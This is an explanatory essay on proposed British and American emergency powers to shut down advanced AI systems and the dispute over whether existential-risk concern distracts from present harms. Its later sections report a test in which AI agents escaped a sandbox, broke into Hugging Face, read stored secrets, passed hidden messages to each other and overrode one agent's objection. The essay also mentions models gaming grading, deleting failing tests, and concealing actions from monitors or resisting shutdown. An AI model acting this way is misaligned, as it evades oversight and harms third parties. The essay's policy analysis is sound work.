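# Emergency Government Powers over Advanced AI, and the Argument That They Distract from Present Harms

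## What each side claims, and the terms needed to follow the dispute

Emergency government powers over advanced AI would let a minister or official order a company to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system that threatens mass harm. Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed such powers in 2026. Supporters fear an irreversible catastrophe. Critics of this focus on catastrophe say it draws attention and law-making away from harms AI already causes, such as sexual deepfakes and disinformation.

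Supporters of emergency powers point out that the leading AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost any mental task, and that some of these companies' own chief executives have signed a warning about human extinction. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron called this the most pressing issue facing humanity and guessed that Britain had perhaps five years to act (Hansard, 2026). Governments usually regulate only after people have been hurt and evidence has built up. Supporters argue that this would be too late for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake, so the power to stop a dangerous system has to exist before anyone needs it. Another Conservative, Lord Goldsmith, asked whether data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, should have emergency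 shutdown mechanisms as nuclear power plants do.

On the other side, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely, and that focusing on it may be harmful. This is because governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, funders have limited money, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Surveillance, disinformation and biased automated decisions are already happening and are well documented. Rules designed for machines that do not exist may also suit existing ones badly. For example, limits on the open release of models could interfere with rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

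Many people hold both concerns. In the same Lords debate, Baroness Foster spoke of unregulated talking toys and of young people who had taken their lives after forming attachments to chatbots, and she also called superintelligence the riskiest type of AI. Baroness Cass shared the worry about children but said that superintelligence worried her even more. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction risk to continue. They object to making that risk a global priority, and they answer the claim that everything can be a priority at once by saying that attention is finite. The dispute is therefore largely about which risks should come first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also had to set priorities in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to guide. They narrowed the new edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability,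 dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered, but keeping AI-generated sexual imagery and manipulation. The narrower scope can be read as distraction or as a division of labour, since a United Nations panel considers the broader concerns.

The public argument took its present shape in 2023. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on the next generation of AI, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. California's legislators debated catastrophic-risk bills in 2024 and 2025. By mid-2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an amendment to a British cyber-security bill, which the UK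 Parliament lists as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that on 23 July two members of the US House of Representatives, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), days after OpenAI announced that one of its models had gone rogue in a security test.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse that leaves survivors but from which civilisation never recovers. Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause, in this dispute chiefly deepfakes and disinformation. The distraction claim is that emphasising existential risk takes attention, resources or legislation away from present harms. It combines several causal claims, because public worry, research budgets and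 parliamentary timetables can each change without the others.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, using the phrase only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They write that this would require a system to have the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026, five months before OpenAI's announcement, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. People who use AI can also create severe danger. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists loss of control alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, the last of which could amplify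 the other three.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. This definition is too vague for a statute, so legislators often use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, or its cost, above which a rule applies. A regulator can check the figure before the model has done anything. But training computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and a threshold set in dollars corresponds to more computation as computing gets cheaper.

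An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot switch off the copies. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If the developer hosts the model, it can at least cut off the user who found the jailbreak.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice recording that falsely shows a real person. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or intimate images, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. It includes stolen private photographs and sexual deepfakes, but not other deepfakes such as a faked speech by a politician. Misinformation is false or misleading content of any origin, and disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive.

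### Three kinds of control

The phrase "kill switch" runs together legal instruments that work at different moments and fail for different reasons.

A shutdown power is a government's legal authority to order someone to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system or data centre that is already running. An official may use the power only after a certain event or finding, called the trigger.

Shutdown capability is the technical means that a developer or data centre keeps ready for obeying a shutdown order. A legislature can require it years before any emergency. It can also require it without giving any official the power to order a shutdown, in which case the company alone decides when to stop. Giving officials that power without requiring the capability seems worse, since a minister could then lawfully order a shutdown that nobody was able to carry out. Both the British amendment and the American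 bill combine the power to order a shutdown with a duty to maintain the capability.

A ban or a licensing requirement applies before development. Lord Fairfax urged the government to ban the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international prohibition. Lord Goldsmith wanted a prohibition unless and until people know how to control such systems. Fairfax argued that superintelligent systems would not allow people to pull the plug. If he is right, a shutdown order, which is a milder measure than a ban, would be useless against superintelligence but could still help with weaker systems, early failures and human misuse. The German broadcaster DW reports a similar concern about the American proposal, that models may one day become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. It adds that any such law would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

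A ban avoids the problem of stopping a system that resists, but it requires defining a system nobody has yet built and gives up whatever good the forbidden research would have done. Richards and colleagues ask why, if superintelligence is a plausible existential risk, we should not stop all AI research now. They suspect that most AI researchers would refuse, and take the refusal as a sign that those researchers do not really believe in the danger. That inference is hasty, because someone who thinks the danger is real but modest could reasonably reject a ban and still want a working off switch, which gives up far less while nothing goes wrong.

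### What emergency law requires

Governments already hold exceptional powers for floods, epidemics and attacks, and the law that grants them usually contains five restraints: a stated trigger, proportionality, review by a court, reporting to the legislature and an end date. Under Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, for example, the Crown or a senior minister may make emergency regulations only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and the need is urgent. Their effect must be proportionate to the emergency. The government must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Approved regulations still lapse after 30 days, although ministers may make new ones. Whoever makes the regulations must take into account the need for Parliament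 and the higher courts to be able to conduct proceedings about them, and the regulations may not amend the Human Rights Act.

These restraints could be applied to AI fairly easily. Proportionality would favour suspending one account or slowing one model over closing a data centre that a hospital also depends on. Court review lets a company challenge an order when an official has misread the evidence. Reporting lets legislators learn of an order that both the government and the company might prefer to keep quiet. An end date requires the government to justify each extension, whereas without one the company would have to argue for lifting the order. Neither the British amendment nor the American bill sets an end date for a shutdown order.

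The trigger is harder to define. A rule that lets officials act only after damage has happened is easy to check, but it comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The British wording, "about to occur", allows them to act earlier, but with AI that means acting on a forecast that specialists may dispute.

General emergency law also leaves a gap. Its regulations require an emergency and expire within a month, so they might be used to order a shutdown but could hardly create a standing duty to install and test the equipment needed to carry it out. That duty would need ordinary legislation, passed when there is no emergency, which is one reason supporters of shutdown powers want a new law.

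### Five tests of a good rule

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A law against deepfakes raises much the same questions, and the same five tests can be applied to both.

1. The rule reaches the harm. A duty on companies that host models does nothing about an open-weight copy on a private computer. In the same way, a penalty for sharing sexual deepfakes leaves the software that makes them untouched.
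2. Officials or companies can observe the trigger. A complaint from the person in a picture is easy to recognise. Whether a model has concealed what it can do is a research question.
3. Somebody can carry the rule out, with the staff, the equipment and the time that they would really have.
4. The rule limits mistakes and lets someone review them. A company can restore a wrongly suspended model, and a platform can restore a wrongly deleted video, but the clinic that relied on the model has lost those days and the video may have concerned last week's election.
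5. Outsiders can measure the effects. This is where the two kinds of harm differ most. Investigators can in principle count abusive images before and after a law, though Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and how severe such abuse is remain limited. A rule that prevented a catastrophe would leave nothing to count. The best available substitutes are things like drills, which show how fast a company can stop a model and say little about whether anyone will ever need it to.

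The measurement test therefore favours laws on frequent harms before anyone has examined a particular statute. A catastrophe law that fails the test may still be worth having, but its supporters have to argue for it on other grounds.

### Why "better" is contested

Two people could agree on how a rule scores on every test and still disagree about whether to pass it, because they weigh rare, vast losses and common, smaller ones differently. The usual way to compare these losses is by expected loss, which is the probability of an event, *p*, times the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose extinction would kill eight billion people. At a chance of one in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is 800,000 deaths a year, and at one in 100 million it is 80. A rule can only reduce *p*, and one that cut it by a hundredth would save 8,000 expected lives a year in the first case and fewer than one in the second.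 Whether the rule looks important or negligible beside a law that spared 10,000 people a year from sexual deepfakes therefore depends on *p*, which nobody can measure.

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity vary widely. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that the chief executive of Anthropic puts it at between 10% and 25%. Richards and colleagues think it remote. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree, with some finding extinction plausible and others expecting that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They describe the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They also describe what they call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

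Richards and colleagues object to multiplying probability by loss, at least when the loss is treated as infinite. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that because damnation is infinitely bad, it is rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists. An infinite loss times any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would always outrank every lesser problem, and nobody sets priorities that way. They point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, though an impact could end the species. The objection is sound against anyone who argues from infinity, but much weaker against someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, because a finite calculation would then already put the risk near the top of the list. The asteroid comparison is similarly weak because it depends on the probability from AI being known to be low, which is the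 point in dispute.

The two sides disagree partly about how much warning there would be. Richards and colleagues expect plenty, because an AI that could do without people would need automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, and each step towards those would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. On that view, legislators can wait. Those who want emergency powers doubt that the signs will be so clear, or that competing companies will pay attention to them. Yet a checkpoint is only useful if somebody has the authority and the means to halt development there. People who rely on checkpoints therefore have some reason to want a shutdown power as well, provided that passing it does not take up parliamentary time they would rather spend on present harms.

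## Britain's proposed last-resort powers and the existential-risk argument for them

Britain's proposed power to shut down AI began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates 2018 rules that oblige operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect their computer networks. It extends those rules to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' IT. Sobel (2026) proposed the shutdown power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By early June he had eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

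### What the amendment would do

NC12 would allow the Secretary of State, the responsible cabinet minister, to make regulations creating "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The powers would not exist until the regulations were made, and the minister could choose not to make them.

Once the regulations existed, the minister could give a direction only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

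1. Something has compromised the security or operation of one or more of the computer networks that the bill covers.
2. The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes: large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant degradation of Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is far below extinction. If criminals used a popular chatbot to write the software for an attack that closed dozens of hospitals, a minister could probably invoke the power, even though the chatbot only did what its users asked.

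The first condition makes the trigger fairly easy to observe, since engineers can usually tell whether a network has been broken into. A break-in may not even be required, because UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) defines a compromise to include anything that enables unauthorised access. But the condition excludes some of the dangers that most worry supporters of shutdown powers. A model that helped somebody build a biological weapon would not compromise a network, so this would not count as an emergency under the amendment, however many lives were at risk.

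Unreleased models fall outside it too. NC12 covers an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. An experimental model that escaped from a developer's test and broke into a power company's network would meet neither condition. The gap is awkward because the OpenAI incident in July, which preceded the American bill, happened in a test.

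The amendment is more thorough about shutdown capability. The regulations would have to require data centres used to train, deploy or operate AI to install the equipment needed to obey an order, provide secure channels for the minister to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not resume work until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. These duties are sensible after a real emergency, but they could prolong the damage from a mistaken order, because the amendment contains no quicker way for a data centre that had done nothing wrong to resume work. The amendment also leaves the frequency of the exercises and the required speed of a shutdown to the regulations.

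Failing to meet these duties would be an offence. The regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designated, close premises, turn off systems and take any other action necessary to control the risk if they reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence or might be about to. Whoever used these powers would have to give the operator written reasons as soon as reasonably practicable and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel or vary the requirements and order compensation.

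That right applies to the enforcement powers, and the amendment provides no equivalent for the original shutdown direction. A company that obeyed at once would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a minister's decision, in which compensation is hard to obtain. It would have a better remedy if it held out until officials came to switch off its machines, so the amendment rewards delay when the government would want speed. This looks like a drafting oversight that a short amendment could correct.

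Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to report to Parliament on what had been ordered and why, and do whatever was reasonable to get the report debated in both Houses. The direction could continue without either House's approval, whereas regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse without such approval. NC12 also does not expressly require a shutdown to be proportionate. A minister would have to publish a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'", even if nobody ever wrote the regulations.

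### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June together with nearly twenty other new clauses, on subjects from food supply to election security. When speakers in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) mentioned kill switches, they mostly meant hidden ones that they feared were in Chinese-made components. One MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered that somebody could remotely disable hundreds of their imported buses. The worry also applies to Sobel's proposal, because a channel through which a minister can switch off every large AI data centre would be an attractive target for a hostile state.

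The bill left the Commons without the clause. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system. His version adds duties on AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and penalties of up to two years in prison. Its definition of an emergency also includes one caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". This partly closes the gap for unreleased models, because the minister could order the shutdown of the data centre running the escaped experimental model, though not of the model itself.

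Inserting the penalties during the revision moved the later paragraphs down by one, but the drafters did not update the cross-references. In the text that the UK Parliament published in late August, the duty to tell a company of its right to go to court therefore refers to the paragraph on prison terms instead of the one on enforcement powers. A court could probably work out what the drafters meant, but it would be bad to need a court for that during an emergency.

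Lord Clement-Jones also tabled a narrower alternative. It would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for some frontier systems, inspect them, and require a company to suspend or restrict one that failed. The institute could act before anything had gone wrong if a system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential networks. Regulations would have to provide for notice and appeal. The proposal seems better suited to a danger that specialists discover in testing. But unlike the last-resort clause, it depends on a test revealing the danger.

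The Lords considered the bill in Grand Committee, where peers take no votes, so a clause cannot advance there if a minister objects. In September the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal. Ministers were already seeking a different power in the same bill. Amendments they published in August would let them order companies in critical sectors to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's products where they saw a risk to national security. Unlike NC12, these amendments expressly require an order to be necessary and proportionate. They also allow more secrecy. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, and that they could forbid the company receiving the order from discussing it.

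By October the government itself was discussing loss of control. In a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI told MPs that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026). He said that officials were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm, and that the government was considering how the bill could protect better against "loss of control risks", for example through the reporting of near misses. He did not mention a shutdown power. The statement opened with deepfake fraud and tools that make nude images of real people.

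The government had refused a power to switch AI off, but it later sought a wide power to inspect it. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) expressed alarm at what appears to be the same clause. She said it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that did not comply, and she complained that Parliament would have about a day to examine it.

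In early December 2026 the bill was still not law. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). That article describes duties to report incidents and warn customers, but no shutdown power. At this stage the two Houses settle their remaining differences and cannot ordinarily raise a new subject, so supporters of last-resort powers will probably need another bill. They will also need the government's support. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that MPs rejected one Conservative-backed change on 24 November by 278 votes to 93, and that no Labour MP voted for it.

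Sobel has also put forward a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without government support.

### The argument in five steps

The argument for last-resort powers goes roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot guarantee that they will keep control of advanced AI.
2. If they lose control, the loss to humanity may be irreversible.
3. Events may move faster than Parliament can legislate.
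4. Companies' own incentives to stop a dangerous system are too weak.
5. The authority to stop it, and the means of doing so, must therefore exist beforehand.

Few people in the field would dispute the first step as worded. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, went much further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. In February, the International AI Safety Report had found no immediate risk of this kind.

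The argument's first step supports a shutdown power only if it means that loss of control is reasonably likely, not just that nobody can guarantee against it, and that an order could stop the form it took. These requirements are in tension, because a system that had copied itself to computers around the world would be very dangerous, but switching off one building would do little to stop it. If the system were still running in one known building, cutting the electricity might stop it whether or not the model cooperated. The power is therefore most useful after the operators have lost control of a system and before it has spread. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and the case for regular emergency exercises depends on it being short.

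The second step depends largely on irreversibility. Because a company can restart a wrongly suspended system and nobody could undo a takeover, it can make sense to stop a system that is probably safe. This is a good argument where the harm is irreversible, but most of what NC12 calls catastrophic is reversible, such as power cuts, from which countries recover. For those emergencies, supporters need the more ordinary argument that a shutdown would do less damage than it prevented.

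The bill's history supports the third step. MPs gave it a Second Reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, about five months before the June debate, and it had still not become law eleven months after that reading. Yet Parliament can legislate quickly in an emergency. The government introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Ministers could also try emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. Britain could therefore probably create the legal authority to order a shutdown within days, though that may not be soon enough. But it could not install switching equipment and train staff in a thousand-rack data centre in that time. The third step is thus a better argument for the duties on data centres than for the minister's power, although public discussion of the "kill switch" has mostly been about the power.

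NC12 has its own problem with speed, because it only permits ministers to make regulations. If Parliament had passed it and ministers had then spent two years consulting on the details, they would have had no last-resort power in an emergency during that time. Supporters who take the third step seriously should want a deadline for the regulations.

The fourth step does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A developer that halts its best model loses revenue at once and may lose customers to a rival, while much of the harm from carrying on would fall on other people. Companies do have reasons to stop, including lawsuits and their reputations, and they will usually notice a problem before any official does. A data centre that only rents out computers, however, may be under contract to keep a customer's model running and may know nothing about what the model is doing. If it shut the model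 down because of a rumour, the customer could sue. A lawful order would protect it, which is a reason for the power even if every company involved is conscientious. Narayan seems to accept the general point, since he told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks.

The government therefore accepts much of the argument but has so far not accepted its conclusion. This is consistent, because the conclusion follows only if an order would work often enough, and if mistaken orders and attacks on the switch itself would not do more harm than the power would prevent. The four earlier steps establish neither condition.

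### Are the probabilities good enough to act on?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, object to an earlier step in the argument. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they examine the ways to estimate such a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of similar crashes, but there is no record of events similar to extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a physical theory, but there is no such theory of AI takeover. Without either, they argue, an estimate is only a personal judgement expressed as a number.

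Pooling many people's judgements does not obviously help. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A good record on elections or oil prices also doesn't show that a person can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, because events this rare would almost never reveal a forecaster's mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts people's freedom must give them reasons they can examine, and an expert's hunch is not such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

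I think this objection is strong against banning a line of research on the basis of a survey estimate of a 5% chance of doom, but weaker against last-resort powers.

To use NC12, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to an actual compromise of a network. Investigators can gather evidence about that, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of extinction. The power would also be useful against a very large but otherwise ordinary cyber-attack, so it comes close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of doing some good even if the extreme risk is negligible.

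Supporters can add that a government that decides against a shutdown power because estimates of the risk are poor is still acting on an estimate. It is treating the risk as too small to justify the power's drawbacks, and it has no better evidence for that assumption.

The objection still partly applies to the duties on data centres. Data centres would have to buy equipment and hold exercises every year, even without an emergency, and a government that wanted to impose very expensive precautions would again have to justify them with a guess about rare events. The cost of the precautions therefore matters, but neither version of the clause includes a figure.

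### Models run abroad

The Cabinet Office refused the clause, objecting that a British order cannot stop a model that runs in another country. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned of an AI takeover, made the same objection to the BBC in September 2026. The objection gives a government reluctant to legislate a reason to leave the power out, but to someone who expects a takeover, it means that Britain could pass the clause and remain almost as exposed as before.

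It is hard to deny Smith's point that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones. A British customer's request may travel to a data centre in Virginia and back in about a second. The minister can send officials to close premises in Manchester, but not in Virginia. The Lords version would place duties on AI providers as well as data centres, so a foreign company with British staff and assets might well obey an order to stop serving British customers. But the model would keep running for everybody else, and it could still attack British networks from abroad.

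An order that only cuts off British use can still be worth having. Suppose an AI agent that helps run several water companies starts sending dangerous instructions to their pumps. Disconnecting it in Britain would protect the water supply, wherever the model was. The government's own power over suppliers might also achieve this, since it covers services provided from outside the United Kingdom. But ministers must first consult the company and the supplier if reasonably practicable, unless doing so would harm national security, and must allow a reasonable period for compliance. The power seems designed for removing a risky supplier over some months, and an emergency might require something faster.

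Supporters also hope that other countries would adopt similar powers, especially the United States, which has the most capable models. If Americans were then trying to stop a system, Britain could prevent it from continuing to run in Britain. This is plausible, but the benefit would depend on a foreign law that does not yet exist.

One drawback is that foreign developers could release their models in Britain later, or not at all, if they found British rules burdensome. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those figures show that developers can delay or withhold releases in a medium-sized market, but they reflect existing rules and do not directly measure the effect of a shutdown power, which a company might never encounter.

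The objection is thus close to decisive against the idea that Britain could prevent a global catastrophe by itself, but much weaker against a power meant to protect British services from AI they already use. NC12's definition of an emergency is better suited to protecting those services, although its supporters have often argued for it as a way to prevent a global catastrophe.

### A worked example

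A calculation shows how much depends on whether an order would work. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.1% chance of an AI emergency that would cause $10 trillion of damage, and that a shutdown order would prevent the damage 20% of the time. The power is then worth

0.001 × 0.20 × $10 trillion = $2 billion a year.

If there is a 10% chance each year that a minister orders a shutdown by mistake, and each mistake costs $5 billion, the expected cost is $0.5 billion a year. The power's expected benefit still exceeds its cost by $1.5 billion a year. But if the order works only 1% of the time, perhaps because most dangerous models run abroad, the benefit falls to $0.1 billion a year, which is less than the cost.

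| Chance that the order works | Expected benefit a year | Expected cost of mistakes a year | Net value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | zero |
| 1% | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |

The 20% must include only cases in which the order prevents damage that would otherwise have happened, not those in which the developer would have stopped the model anyway. The calculation also leaves out the cost of equipment and exercises, and the risk that a hostile state gains control of the switch.

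Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has some force here. If the order works 20% of the time, the power breaks even when the yearly chance of an emergency is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Nobody can say with confidence whether the true chance is higher or lower. Someone who shares Christiano's view would put it far higher, and on that estimate the power would be worth having even if it hardly ever worked.

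Legislators have more influence over the other numbers. Exercises make an order more likely to work, and agreements with other governments would help more. Mistakes would be less costly if the law required proportionality and provided a quick way to reopen a data centre that a minister had closed in error. With the 1% chance of success, cutting the cost of a mistake from $5 billion to $500 million would reduce the expected cost to $50 million a year, and the power would again be worth having, by a narrow margin.

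## The OpenAI test models that escaped, and the American AI Kill Switch Act

An American shutdown law would matter much more than a British one, because most of the models that a British order could not stop run in the United States. The AI Kill Switch Act reached the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. The bill's sponsors present it as a response to that incident, but it probably would not have covered what happened.

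### The July incident

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had weakened their usual refusals so that the test would show the most they could do. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's security team had already detected the intrusion and begun to contain it when OpenAI got in touch.

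The agents, copies of the models working on their own, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

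In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. It attributed most of the damage to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages and divided up the work. Some refused to join in because the intrusion was plainly unauthorised, but at least one dropped its objection after another agent told it to go ahead. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up. The break-in did not improve their scores.

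OpenAI could stop the models once it understood what they were doing, so the incident was not loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's strict sense. The failure was in detection. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later found that the version in use by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

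The incident partly supports Richards and colleagues, who expect plenty of warning, since nobody died and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But the company had failed to recognise smaller warnings for about seven weeks, which suggests that warnings are easier to miss than Richards and colleagues assume.

### What the bill requires

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The draft that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in late June. The sponsors were evidently working on the subject before they knew about the break-in, which may explain why the bill fits the break-in so poorly.

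The bill applies only to companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, measured at American cloud prices. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The U.S. Congress draft requires both dollar thresholds, though some press reports treat them as alternatives. The bill would not cover a developer that published an open-weight model and sold no access to it, however much the training had cost.

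The revenue condition could also exclude new models if it applies to each model separately rather than to all of a developer's large models together. A model released in March would have earned nothing in the previous year, so under that reading the bill would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

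Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not specify how quickly they must be able to act. It also does not require exercises, which Britain's NC12 would require.

Lieu's office describes a graduated framework in which the response matches the severity of the incident, but the bill's text only tells the Secretary to consider requiring one. The milder measures include slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill should require the option of a backup or earlier version rather than leave it to the rules, because it would matter a lot to a hospital that relied on the model.

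Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

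In each case, the event must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

Only the second kind of incident requires damage. The definition of the fourth lists serious examples, such as a system altering its safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own parameters, but is not limited to them. Read literally, it could cover a coding assistant deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. OpenAI acknowledges that current models take such shortcuts. Since companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, a cautious company might send the department thousands of trivial reports, and officials could miss an important one.

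The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". If a model were slipping out of control, the order could still come before anyone was hurt, because concealment or an unintended goal would count as a covered incident. The requirement is more restrictive when people misuse a model. A dangerous capability alone would not count, so officials who learned that a model could help terrorists build a weapon would have to wait until someone had used it to cause deaths or great damage. The bill therefore might not have covered the two Anthropic models that a government order took offline in June, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to that episode too.

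An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify its compliance. The Secretary would also have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

### Challenging an order, and ending one

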